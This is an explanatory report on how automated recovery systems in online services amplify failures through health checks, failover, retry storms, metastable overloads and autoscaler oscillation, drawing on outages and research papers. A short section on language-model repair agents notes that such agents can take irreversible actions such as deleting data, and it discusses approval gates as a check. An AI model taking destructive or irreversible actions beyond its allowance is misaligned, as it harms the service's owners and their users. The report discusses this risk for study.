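# How automated recovery systems can make failures worse: repair loops, rerouting and autoscaling

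## What automated recovery does and how it can make a failure worse

Automated recovery is software that detects a fault in a computer service and tries to correct it without waiting for a person. Every large online service relies on it. An email provider or a cloud company (a business that rents out computing power and storage) may run many thousands of servers, and on an ordinary day some of them crash, lose their network connection or fill their disks. Technicians could not fix all these faults by hand before users noticed, so engineers write programs to do it.

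Automated repair usually works, and nobody outside the company hears of it, but sometimes it enlarges the fault. In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, traffic software redirected requests from unresponsive servers to working ones. This normally protects the service, but this time it made matters worse, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). The pattern is much older than that outage. In *Failure Recovery*, Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2016) reviewed major outages at Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Skype and concluded that "death by failure recovery" is a common problem. They argue from well-known cases and give no rate, so we can conclude that the problem recurs among big outages, but not how often recovery goes wrong overall.

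### One request and the programs around it

Suppose someone opens a web mailbox. The browser's request first reaches a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming requests over many identical servers. The server that receives the request fetches the messages from a database, which keeps several copies of each message, called replicas, on different machines. The server then builds the page and sends it back to the browser through the load balancer.

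Automated recovery can act at every point on that path. Every few seconds the load balancer runs a *health check* on each server, a test that decides whether the server counts as working. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists three strategies: liveness checks, which establish only that the server is running; local checks, which look at its own software and disks; and dependency checks, which also test whether it can reach the things it needs, such as the database. When a server fails the check several times in a row, the load balancer sends that server's share of requests to the others. This is *failover*, moving traffic or duties from a component judged faulty to another one. Failover also happens between whole data centres.

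If the database doesn't answer the server's query within a set time, the server sends the query again. A single *retry* adds almost no load and often succeeds. When thousands of clients whose requests failed or timed out all retry at the same moment, the surge of repeated requests is called a *retry storm*.

A program that hangs may need a restart. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, checks programs with two separate tests, called readiness and liveness probes. A program that fails its readiness probe is taken out of service until it recovers, while one that fails its liveness probe can be terminated. AWS's *Configure probes and load balancer health checks* advises engineers to keep the two probes independent. With the wrong liveness settings, Kubernetes can terminate a program that was only briefly busy.

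When a database's storage machine loses contact with a replica, it looks for free space elsewhere and makes a new copy, a process called *re-replication*. An *autoscaler* adds servers to a group or removes them according to a measured signal such as processor use. It can also replace servers that fail their health checks.

Engineers call the software that configures, places and repairs these parts the *control plane*, to distinguish it from the machines that answer users. The distinction matters in an outage because the control plane also runs on computers with limited capacity, and it gets most of its work when many other things are broken.

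Each of these mechanisms is sensible alone, but Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer*, a consultancy's account of its own case, shows how they can combine to make a failure worse. The health check on each server required a response from the database. Under very heavy load the database became slow, the checks timed out, and the load balancer removed the servers. The autoscaler then began replacing them. With no servers left to query it, the database fell idle, the checks passed again, traffic returned, and the cycle repeated. Each round made the application completely unavailable for a few minutes. The alarm never went off because it was set to call an engineer after 15 minutes of downtime, and no round lasted that long.

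The servers in that story were fine, but the database was slow, so the check marked every server as broken at once. AWS's *Failure management* warns of a milder version, in which a check includes a dependency the program could do without, so losing that dependency takes down an essential service.

### The cycle, and what it takes for granted

All of these mechanisms run the same cycle. A program measures something, such as whether a server answered or how busy the processor is. It compares the reading with a rule, picks an action and carries it out. Then it waits for the action to take effect and measures again. The wait is needed because a new server takes time to start and a new replica takes time to fill. A program that measures too early will still detect the old fault and act on it a second time.

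The cycle works well when faults are few, they are independent of one another, and the program measures them correctly. Each repair is then small and local, and there is plenty of healthy equipment to rely on.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, gives an example of how many failures failover can absorb. Each cluster (a group of servers working as a unit) breaks above 5,000 requests per second, and the peak load is 19,000. Four clusters can carry that peak, so the chapter calls for about six, which leaves two to spare. If two fail, the remaining four handle 4,750 requests per second each and users notice nothing. If a third fails, the same failover rule sends more than 6,300 to each of the last three and overloads them all.

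Losing a third cluster seems unlikely if we assume that clusters fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six clusters is down one hour in a hundred. If they fail independently, three or more will be down together for about two hours in every 100,000, compared with 1,000 hours if the downtime comes from a shared bug that takes out all six at once. Servers in the same service run the same software, read the same configuration and often draw on the same power and network, so they can easily fail together.

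Guo and colleagues give cases in which each part of the assumption failed. In September 2009, Google took a few Gmail servers offline for routine maintenance. Its engineers had underestimated the load after a recent upgrade, so there was less spare capacity than they thought. Some request routers became overloaded, the recovery mechanism moved their traffic to other routers, and within minutes every router was overloaded.

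During the Amazon disruption of April 2011, parts of the system that were meant to fail independently failed together. A network outage cut many storage machines off from their replicas at the same time, and the software treated the replicas as dead. When the network came back, these machines all searched for disk space at once to make new copies. The old replicas still existed, and the system kept their space reserved as a precaution until the new copies were ready. Storage ran out, and many machines were stuck waiting for space that could not become free until they had finished copying. Amazon divides its data centres into zones so that a fault in one should not affect the others, but the disruption spread because several zones shared a control plane, and requests from the failing zone filled its queues. The shared repair machinery widened the fault's *blast radius*, which is the share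 of a system that a fault or an action can affect.

On leap day 2012, a bug in Microsoft's Azure cloud prevented virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which share one physical server) from starting. The recovery system misdiagnosed this as a fault in the physical server, so it shut that server down and restarted its virtual machines on healthy servers, where they hit the same bug. The system then shut down more servers and moved their virtual machines in turn. Guo and colleagues consider recovery that copies or restarts work elsewhere especially dangerous, because any fault in the work moves with it.

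Some designers have built in a defence against this last kind of error. Route 53, Amazon's service for directing users to the right network address, normally leaves out any server that fails its health check. If every server fails the check, the service treats them all as healthy, according to Amazon's documentation. A server that fails its check can sometimes still answer users, so there is nothing to gain from sending them nowhere.

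### What counts as amplification

The *trigger* of a failure is the event that starts it, such as a lost server or a burst of traffic. From here on, *amplification* means that the automated response causes more loss than the trigger would have caused if the system had done nothing.

In another of Google's examples, cluster A handles 1,000 requests per second. Cluster B fails, and the load balancer sends its traffic to A, raising A's load to 1,200. A's servers cannot keep up, so they crash or miss their deadlines, and the rate of successful requests falls well below 1,000. That rate is the *goodput*, the useful work a system completes, excluding wasted or repeated work. Without rerouting, the service would have lost B's 200 requests per second and kept A's 1,000. If goodput falls to, say, 600, the service loses 600 requests per second instead of 200, and the extra 400 is amplification.

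Automated recovery can also make a failure last longer. In September 2010, Facebook had a system that replaced invalid configuration values in its servers' temporary storage with fresh ones from a database. When an invalid value got into the database itself, clients kept requesting a replacement and getting the same bad value, until their requests overwhelmed the database. Engineers corrected the value, but the clients treated each failed query as a sign of another invalid value, so they deleted good values and sent more requests. Guo and colleagues report that only a complete shutdown ended the overload. The invalid value triggered the failure, and the repeated requests formed a *sustaining loop*, which is feedback that keeps a failure going after its trigger is gone. An overload that persists in this way is a *metastable failure*. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and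 colleagues, 2022) found such failures behind outages at all the largest cloud companies.

Three kinds of failure look like amplification but fall outside the definition used here. The first is recovery that does not work. If a server stops because its disk is full, restarts with the disk still full and stops again, users have lost only what they would have lost anyway. The second is a harmful change that involved no automated recovery, as when an engineer sends a bad configuration to every server or types a damaging command. The third is a fault that spreads only because one component depends on another. In the Amazon disruption, 13% of the storage volumes were down but 41% of the databases built on them were stuck, because a database used several volumes and needed all of them. Guo and colleagues call this amplification too, but the narrower definition here excludes it because no repair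 program caused the spread.

Under this definition, saying that automated recovery amplified a failure is a claim about what would have happened without the automation. Engineers can't rerun an outage to check, so the evidence is usually a mechanism they can trace and seldom a measurement. The inference looks safe in the cases above. If Azure's software had left the stuck virtual machines where they were, customers would have lost some work, but the healthy servers would have kept running.

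A bad outcome in one outage also doesn't show that the mechanism was a bad idea. Guo and colleagues borrow the medical maxim "first, do no harm" and treat doing nothing as a serious benchmark, but they don't recommend it as a policy, because they want systems to recover from failures with as little disruption to service as possible and to stay available. The same caution applies to a conjecture by Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about outages. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, Hochstein (2017) proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a subsystem built to improve reliability. He called this a conjecture and offered three examples, all from Amazon. An incident can also involve such a subsystem without the subsystem amplifying a failure. In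 one of his examples, the cause was a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of storage servers.

Even if the conjecture is right, part of the pattern would appear with good recovery software. In a later essay, *The demon of the gaps*, Hochstein describes autoscaling, automatic rollback (returning to an earlier version of a program) and similar devices as ways of improving the odds against some problems. If they deal with those problems, a list of major outages will leave out the failures they repaired and include only those they could not handle or helped to cause.

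### Rules, learned models and repair agents

In every outage described so far, the system followed a *fixed rule*, such as removing a server that fails three checks in a row or creating a new replica when one stops responding. Engineers write down the possible actions in advance, and there are usually only a few. The same reading always triggers the same action within seconds, but that doesn't make the outcome predictable. Azure's rule worked exactly as written, but it acted on thousands of machines that nobody had imagined failing together. Google estimates that a local overload can spread to the whole service in a couple of minutes because load balancers and the programs that place work on servers act so fast.

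A *learned model* replaces part of the rule with an estimate drawn from past data. For example, an autoscaler might use a model trained on months of traffic to forecast the next half hour and set the number of servers to match. The autoscaler can still only add or remove servers, but engineers can no longer read the threshold in the code, and the number may be badly wrong on a day unlike any in the training data. A forecast also lets the autoscaler act early, so it can add servers before the load arrives, but it can also remove them ahead of a drop in traffic that never comes.

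A *repair agent* is an AI system that diagnoses and repairs faults. It is usually built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write prose, code and commands. Boris Tane has proposed making repair agents the first responders to every alert, with a person called in only when the agent encounters something new. Hochstein discusses this proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, whose title is his own forecast.

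An agent with access to a company's tools can do nearly anything an engineer can do at a keyboard, including deleting data. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026), a paper by two IBM researchers, contrasts this with Kubernetes, where a liveness probe returns a yes or a no and a control loop steers the system towards a state declared in advance. Steinder and Franke write that an agent given identical inputs twice may behave differently each time, and that its actions on outside systems are often irreversible. They also point out that no existing operating system separates operations it can undo from those it cannot, or requires higher authority for the irreversible ones. The contrast in design is real enough, but the paper proposes new infrastructure and has no outage data.

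Agents are probably slower than fixed rules on any single decision, because an agent takes an unpredictable number of steps to read logs, diagnose the problem and try possible fixes. This makes it more practical to add an *approval gate*, where an automated action waits for a person's consent. A gate before an agent deletes a database adds a few minutes to a process that already takes several, but requiring approval for every failover would remove the speed that makes failover useful.

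In practice the three kinds run in the same service and react to each other's results. If an agent restarts a group of servers to clear a fault, the servers fail the load balancer's health checks, the load balancer moves their traffic elsewhere, clients retry, and the autoscaler responds to the new load. These responses follow fixed rules and happen before the agent has read its next log.

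## Theory: how retries and rerouted traffic keep an overload going

When Facebook's engineers corrected the bad configuration value in 2010, the database stayed overloaded. Engineers elsewhere had seen the same thing and called it a retry storm, a death spiral, persistent congestion or a cascading failure, depending on which part they were looking at. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) argued in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* that these seemingly different outages fit a single framework. Huang and colleagues extended the framework using about twenty public incidents, and most later theory builds on these two papers.

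### Three states and a loop

A system in the *stable* state has enough spare capacity to recover by itself from a temporary overload. In the *vulnerable* state, it still answers every request under normal conditions, but a large enough trigger can push it into the *metastable failure* state, where the overload sustains itself. Because users get their pages in both the stable and vulnerable states, a service can drift from stable to vulnerable as its traffic grows without anybody noticing.

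Bronson and colleagues had mostly considered surges of load. Huang and colleagues added that a trigger can also cut capacity, as when a rack of servers fails or engineers release inefficient code. Similarly, some sustaining loops cut capacity, while others multiply the load, either by adding requests or by making each request take more work. Spotify had both kinds of added load. After an outage involving retries, its engineers added detailed logging for failed requests, and in a later outage that logging made every retry take more work.

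Other loops reduce capacity. Java programs regularly pause to clear discarded data from memory (garbage collection). If requests pile up, there is more data to sort through, so the pauses get longer, the program works more slowly and still more requests pile up. Huang and colleagues describe a load test at Twitter that set off this loop. Operators reduced the load in steps until it was over 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the success rate was still falling. The rate stayed below target until they restarted the service.

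The framework also gives a rule for how much load is safe. Suppose the system's normal capacity is C, and the loops can multiply load by at most *w* and divide capacity by at most *v*. If the normal load is below C/(*w* × *v*), no temporary trigger can leave the system stuck in overload, because once the trigger is gone, even the most amplified load fits within the most reduced capacity.

Engineers who mistake the trigger for the whole cause may repair the wrong thing. In 2014 a power loss hit SimpleDB, an Amazon database whose storage servers had to check in regularly with a locking service. The locking service became overloaded, the check-ins timed out, and the storage servers retried, which added to the load. After several failures a server gave up and stopped serving data. Amazon's engineers concluded that giving up had hindered the recovery, so they made the servers keep retrying. Huang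 and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can make this loop stronger, and that about a year later a similar failure struck DynamoDB, another Amazon database, whose storage servers kept retrying.

### A retry storm in numbers

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. A background process interferes with the servers and cuts capacity to 600. Clients retry, and the load rises to 1,400. Then the interference stops and capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests per second keep arriving, so the overload remains.

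The retries continue because of the queue, even though a capacity of 1,000 requests per second is plenty for the 700 original requests. Suppose, for illustration, that the servers take requests in order of arrival and that clients stop waiting after three seconds. While capacity is 600, the queue grows by 100 requests per second. After 18 seconds it holds 1,800 requests, which is three seconds of work, and from then on every answer arrives too late. All 700 requests per second now time out, including the 600 that the servers can handle. If clients retry each of them once, the load is 1,400. The servers are as busy as before, but they are working on requests that nobody is waiting for. When capacity returns to 1,000, the queue still grows by 400 requests per second, so the answers are still late and the retries continue.

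The same users and servers can therefore settle into a pattern where clients send each request once, which the servers can easily handle, or one where clients send each request twice, which exceeds the servers' capacity.

If retries can at most double the load, the rule from the previous theory section gives a safe limit of 1,000/2 = 500 requests per second. The service was running at 700, so it was vulnerable before anything went wrong. To end the overload by reducing traffic alone, engineers would have to bring the original load below 500, well under the level the service handled comfortably that morning.

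A vulnerable system fails only if the trigger uses up its spare capacity and lasts long enough for the loop to build up. The spare capacity here is 300 requests per second, so a drop in capacity from 1,000 to 750 would not have caused an overload. Huang and colleagues show that the system recovers if amplification is still below the ratio of capacity to load when the trigger ends. In this example the ratio is 1,000/700, or about 1.43, so the service recovers if retries have added less than 43% to the load by then.

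The initial overload can be tiny. Google gives the example of a server that can accept 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later, on top of the new requests. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and so on. If rejecting a request takes the server significant work, the overload can persist even after the original traffic falls to 9,000 requests per second.

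### When every layer retries

A request usually passes through several programs, and each may have its own retry rule. Google warns that the number of attempts at the lowest layer can be as large as the product of the attempts at every layer. Suppose a browser calls a web server, which calls a mailbox program, which queries a database. The browser, web server and mailbox program each make up to four attempts before reporting failure. If the database is down, the mailbox program sends four queries and reports failure. The web server calls it three more times, which brings the total to 16 queries. The browser then repeats the whole process three more times, so one click produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries.

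Engineers can easily miss this in normal operation, because a click generates 64 queries only in a complete failure. If each query fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of queries per click is (1 − *p*⁶⁴)/(1 − *p*). That is about 1.01 when 1% of queries fail, 2 when half fail, and about 10 when 90% fail. The retry rules therefore seem helpful in small faults, when they add little load, but they add the most load when the database is already failing most of its queries.

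With four attempts at one layer, the safe load is a quarter of capacity, but with four attempts at each of three layers, it falls to one sixty-fourth. That is under 2%, and no company would run its database at so low a load. Huang and colleagues note that with no cap on retries, there is no stable region.

### Rerouted traffic

Retries add requests. Failover keeps the total the same but divides it among fewer machines, which can be just as bad.

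Suppose 100 servers each have a capacity of 100 units and run at 70% of it, for a total load of 7,000 units. After *k* failures, the load balancer spreads that load over the remaining servers, so each carries 7,000/(100 − *k*) units. That is about 78 units with 10 servers down, 87.5 with 20 down, and 100 with 30 down. The 31st failure raises it to 101.4 and overloads all 69 remaining servers at once.

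Users lose no requests during the first 30 server failures. At the 31st, rerouting can start to make the failure worse. Users would lose 31% of their requests without rerouting, but with it they lose all of them if the overloaded servers crash.

The 69 remaining servers can handle 6,900 of the 7,000 units, so if they could reject the excess without using any capacity, users would lose only about 1.4% of their requests. The collapse happens only if servers behave badly under overload, as many do. Google lists several ways this happens. Waiting requests can fill a server's memory until it crashes, or an internal monitoring program may stop the server because it detects no progress. A server may also respond to its health check too late, so the load balancer takes it out of service even though it was still doing some useful work.

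Identical servers then tend to fail one after another. They have the same limit and the load balancer gives them roughly equal shares of the traffic, so if one is at its limit, the rest are too. Small differences, such as which server received a request that takes more work, determine which one fails first. Its traffic moves to the others and pushes them further past their limit. Each crash also adds more load to each survivor than the last, from about 1.5 units when one of 69 remaining servers crashes to about 18 when one of 20 does.

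If the servers share a defect, the collapse starts after fewer failures. Suppose a memory bug makes every server crash above 90 units instead of 100. The 23rd failure is then enough, because the remaining 77 servers must share 7,000 units, or about 90.9 each. The bug would go unnoticed at the usual load of 70. Other defects cause crashes at any load. If a particular request crashes any server that receives it, rerouting or retrying that request crashes another server, much as Azure's software moved faulty virtual machines to healthy hardware in 2012.

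### Why recovery is a vulnerable moment

Even after the original fault is repaired, a system can be unable to handle as much traffic as it did before, at least for a while. In another of Google's examples, a service works at 10,000 requests per second and starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most of the servers are already down, and each one that restarts receives far more than its usual share of requests and crashes again. If only 10% of the servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the rest can recover.

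Restarted servers may also have *cold caches*. A cache is a fast store of recently used data that reduces requests to the database, and it is cold when it is empty. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests per second behind a cache that answers 90% of all requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests per second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The application normally refills the cache quickly by storing the answers it receives from the database. But when the overloaded database answers too late, the application stores nothing, so the cache stays empty and the next requests go to the database as well. Failover to a spare data centre can cause the same problem if the caches there are cold.

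Work that piled up during the outage adds to the load. A database replica that has been offline must copy every change it missed while also keeping up with new ones, and the healthy replicas must supply those changes while they serve users. If new changes arrive faster than the replica can copy them, it never catches up.

An outage disconnects clients at the same moment, so they also tend to return together. If they all wait the same fixed time before reconnecting, they arrive in waves. Google notes that even a brief network fault can synchronize retries this way, and the waves can then amplify themselves. The load in the first second might overwhelm servers that could handle the average load over an hour.

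*When the Cure Is Worse than the Disease*, a conference talk by Porter and Charapko (2025), describes how these problems can combine. Porter is an engineer at Meta, and Charapko worked on both papers that set out the framework. In what they call *recovery cascades*, the recovery of one system starts recovery work in the next. This work can grow at each step. It can also spread back to systems that had already recovered and overload them, which starts the failure again. Their example was a worldwide message bus, a system that carries data between other programs. One example from one company can't show how common such cascades are, but it does mean that testing each system's recovery separately could miss them.

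### Failures made to order

Huang and colleagues also produced metastable failures on purpose. To test the retry loop, they ran MongoDB, a common database, on three servers, with a client that waited three seconds for a response to each request, then retried up to four times. After a minute of normal operation, they reduced the main server's processing capacity for about ten seconds. They ran each test for 500 seconds to see whether the system would eventually recover.

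| Processor cut | Length of cut | Requests per second before the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 per second and goodput fell by about 90%, to 600 per second, even though the servers had their full processing power back.

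The system recovered fully from the shorter trigger, but a trigger one second longer caused a failure that would have lasted until somebody intervened. No engineer could have diagnosed the fault and acted within those ten seconds. The one-second margin is specific to this set-up, because Huang and colleagues chose a load that made the system vulnerable, and a real service has many more parts.

The researchers tested the cache loop with a web application, a database of 34.6 million entries and a cache from which they deleted the most popular items. At low request rates, the system recovered even when they emptied the cache completely. As the rate increased, smaller losses were enough to prevent recovery for the full hour they watched. Raising the time limit for requests from one second to two made the system harder to overload, because more answers arrived in time for the application to store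 them. However, a longer limit also means the application takes longer to detect a request that really has failed.

In a third experiment, a small Java program reproduced the garbage collection loop from Twitter. Queues and pauses stayed long even after the request rate came down. Giving the program more memory let it withstand longer interruptions but didn't remove the loop.

### Finding the boundary in advance

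Engineers want to find the boundary before the service crosses it, but testing every combination of load, queue length, time limit and retry rule on real servers would take far too long. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) proposed doing most of the search on models that are quick to run, then testing only the few combinations that look dangerous on real servers. Several of them work at AWS, where they have begun to apply the method to control planes.

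In one example, a server can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. The client waits five seconds and retries up to five times, and the queue holds at most 150 requests.

The model that takes the least computation is a continuous-time Markov chain, a mathematical description of a system that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Here a state is the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. The model gives the most likely next move from each state, and the researchers draw these moves as arrows on a map. In one part of the map the arrows lead back to an empty queue. Beyond roughly 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting to retry, they lead towards a full queue with many retries, and the system gets stuck. Drawing the map takes milliseconds, so an engineer can change a setting and quickly see how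 the boundary moves.

The model also allows a precise definition of metastability. Roughly, a system is metastable if its states form separate groups and it takes much longer to move from one group to another than to settle into one. A stuck system might therefore escape eventually by chance, but not soon enough to help its owners.

Isaacs and colleagues simulated individual requests and timers over five minutes at the normal 5 requests per second, ten minutes at 15, and then half an hour at 5 again. The server never recovered when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for 35. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes the server 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as the client will wait, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. With the longer queue, the server turns fewer requests away, but the queue fills up with requests that clients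 have already abandoned.

The next step after the simulation is an emulator, which runs on Amazon's real servers and communication software but sleeps for a set time instead of doing the service's actual work. It reproduced the failure with the long queue. But after the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet explained the difference. The last step is a stress test of the real service. Isaacs and colleagues say the earlier results have little practical value to the people who run a service until such a test confirms them.

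### Why companies accept the risk

Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, argued that engineers should not make it their goal to stay on the safe side of the boundary, even if they can locate it. In some systems this is impossible, and in others it means buying a lot of equipment that mostly sits idle. Charapko's slides show a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second, a normal load of 750 and a safe limit of 500. To make 750 safe with the same retry behaviour, the owner would need to increase capacity to 1,500 to prevent a failure that may never happen.

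In the cache example, the database would need ten times the capacity to handle the full load without its cache, and systems use a cache to avoid that expense.

Charapko would rather have engineers accept the vulnerable state and make failure less likely. He advises them to learn how their systems and traffic behave, design the systems to withstand common triggers, and protect the parts that are hardest to expand quickly, such as databases. His first example of a trigger they could avoid is automated recovery. If time limits are too short for an unreliable network, the software treats slow servers as dead and starts unnecessary recoveries, which use capacity that could have served users.

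The argument about cost seems right for most commercial services. It is weaker for control planes, because other systems need them in order to recover. The owner of a shared control plane pays for the spare capacity but bears only part of the loss when it fails, so a choice that is efficient for the owner may be bad for everyone else. Charapko's approach also requires engineers to know how vulnerable their system is, which Huang and colleagues concede is usually a best guess in a large, complex system.

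### What the models leave out

A system below the safe limit cannot get stuck, but the limit doesn't give the probability that a system above it will fail. That probability depends on how often triggers of each size and length occur. The maximum amplification is also hard to know in advance, because it depends on every retry rule along the path, including those in customers' software.

Huang and colleagues represent the whole system as one load and one capacity, so their equations don't track where traffic goes when a server fails. Isaacs and colleagues model separate services, but they had simulated no more than three in a chain, and their models leave out the load balancer's behaviour and competition for processors. The Markov chain also replaces individual timers with averages, and its predictions become less accurate as retries multiply, which is when accuracy matters most. The rerouting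 arithmetic assumes that servers are equal, that traffic moves instantly and that every request takes the same amount of work.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, raise the more basic objection that the framework describes symptoms rather than their cause. In their account, the underlying fault is a circle of components that would each settle down after a shock if left alone, but whose corrections disturb one another. The failure occurs when the system keeps giving the disturbing actions priority. This fits the Cloudsoft case well, where the health check and the autoscaler each followed a reasonable rule but together kept taking the application down.

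They simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, with clients that retry every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge, but a larger one leaves a backlog that grows indefinitely. The usual remedy is to cut traffic. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say the server could instead keep retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first, which can prevent the failure without turning users away. The load and capacity figures alone would not have suggested this remedy. The older framework still explains why the overload persists and how far traffic must fall, so the two accounts conflict less than the criticism implies.

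Farahbakhsh and colleagues' other complaint, that the theory covers only overloads, is harder to answer. They report an incident at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, which doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' definition of a metastable failure as an overload. Control theory and operations research might cover it, because people in those fields have long known about such problems, as Brooker (2021) remarked in an otherwise admiring review of Bronson and colleagues' paper.

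## Theory: why autoscalers overshoot, oscillate or remove capacity that is needed

An autoscaler is a feedback controller, like a thermostat, because it repeatedly measures and corrects. Control theory, the mathematics of such controllers, explains how the number of servers can keep rising and falling, as it did at the gaming company. An autoscaler can also remove servers during an outage while following a sensible rule.

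### The rule

Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for that system's built-in autoscaler, gives this rule:

desired servers = ceiling(current servers × measured value / target value)

The ceiling means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose the autoscaler measures processor use, the target is 60%, and 10 servers are running at 90%. The rule gives 10 × 90/60 = 15. Spread over 15 servers, the same work keeps each one 60% busy, so a single correction is enough. (Kubernetes actually counts running copies of a program, several of which can share a machine, but the arithmetic is the same.) By default the autoscaler repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the reading is within 10% of the target, here between 54% and 66%.

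An autoscaler needs several rounds to catch up with a very large surge, because processor use can't exceed 100%. If traffic rises to three times what the 10 servers can handle, the service needs 50 servers to get back to 60%. But measured use is only 100%, so the rule calculates that 17 are needed. Those are soon fully busy too, and the rule gives 29, then 49.

### What delay does

New servers also take time to start in each round. CNCF's *The 3 AM Call* (2026), published by the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a service that ran on machines with graphics processors. Traffic jumped at 06:00, the autoscaler requested more capacity at 06:05, and the first new machines were ready at 06:45, after the surge had ended. In the meantime, between 15% and 20% of requests failed.

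In that case the delay only made the help useless, but it does more damage when an autoscaler doesn't account for the servers it has already ordered. Suppose the five new servers in the example above take 45 seconds to start. After 15 seconds the original 10 are still 90% busy, but the current number is now 15, so the rule gives 15 × 90/60, or 23. After another 15 seconds it gives 35, although 15 would be enough. Kubernetes avoids this mistake by counting servers that are still starting as 0% busy. The average over all 15 is then 60%, and the autoscaler orders no more.

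A simple equation covers the general case. Let *e*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, here the number of servers the service is short of, with a negative number meaning a surplus. At each step the autoscaler corrects a share *K* of the error as it stood *d* steps earlier:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *K* *e*(*t* − *d*)

With no delay and *K* = 1, the error disappears in one step. With a delay, the autoscaler keeps correcting an error it has already acted to correct. The loop settles only if *K* lies between 0 and 2cos(π*d*/(2*d* + 1)). This upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, and about 0.62 with a delay of two. If the loop runs every 15 seconds and servers take two and a half minutes to start, *d* is 10 and the limit is about 0.15.

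At the limit, the error repeats as a wave of constant height. For example, when *d* = 1 and *K* = 1, each error equals the previous one minus the one before that, so the errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeat. For any other delay, substituting a wave of constant height into the equation gives a full cycle of 4*d* + 2 steps and the value of *K* above. A smaller positive *K* makes the wave shrink, and a larger one makes it grow.

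The table follows a service that is suddenly 10 servers short, with a delay of two steps.

| Step | *K* = 0.14 | *K* = 0.3 | *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 4.0 | −10 |
| 6 | 4.6 | −1.1 | −20 |
| 8 | 2.8 | −2.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 40 |

With *K* = 1, the autoscaler orders the full correction every time, and after ten steps the service is 40 servers short, four times as far off as at the start. The next swing leaves it with 70 too many. A real service can't have fewer than zero servers or more than its owner allows, so the number would eventually swing between those limits.

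With *K* = 0.3, the autoscaler overshoots by two or three servers, then settles. With *K* = 0.14, it never overshoots. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the upper limit on *K* for avoiding overshoot as *d*^*d*/(*d* + 1)^(*d* + 1), which is 0.25 for a delay of one step and about 0.15 for two. But with *K* = 0.14, the autoscaler still has too few servers at step 10, while users wait. When servers are slow to start, the owner has to choose between a slow response and an unstable one, unless the autoscaler keeps track of the servers it has already ordered.

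Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, produced the instability in a simulator. A simple threshold autoscaler coped with readings up to two seconds old but performed much worse when the readings were five seconds old. At ten seconds, it swung between the minimum and maximum number of servers, and the load repeatedly reached about three times what the running servers could handle. An autoscaler they built to the Kubernetes specification kept the number of servers within a narrow range under the same traffic and with equally old readings. They credit its 10% tolerance and its rule for removing servers, which uses the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes.

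### When the reading misleads

A controller can also fail with an up-to-date reading, if the reading no longer tracks demand. Processor use is used as a measure of demand because busy servers usually have many users. Suppose 10 servers are running at 60%, exactly on target, when their database slows down. The servers now spend much of their time waiting for the database, which takes almost no processor time, so processor use falls to 30%. The rule gives 10 × 30/60 = 5, and the autoscaler removes half the servers even though users are sending as many requests as before.

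When the database recovers, the five remaining servers face 120% of the load they can handle, plus the retries. The autoscaler must then bring back the servers it removed, and they start with cold caches. The failure would have ended with the database fault, but it continues as an overload, so the autoscaler has amplified it in the sense defined earlier. Slack's autoscaler removed servers for this reason during the company's January 2021 outage.

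In *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, Park (2026) measured how different faults distort the readings. He ran the same workload on six servers in Amazon's cloud, injected faults into three of them and compared the capacity that scaling formulas would have recommended for each group. When he delayed incoming network traffic by 200 milliseconds, programs spent time waiting, and for two of the largest machine types the formula recommended about 17% less capacity than for the healthy servers. When he paused the disks, work piled up and processor use approached 100%, which could double the recommended number of servers. A software fault that dropped half the data packets between the web server and the database also raised processor use, because the programs kept retrying and writing logs.

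So the same formula can err in either direction, depending on what has broken. Park calculated the recommendations without applying them, and his workload came from five simulated users. The results are good evidence of the direction of the first mistake, but not of how the service would have behaved afterwards.

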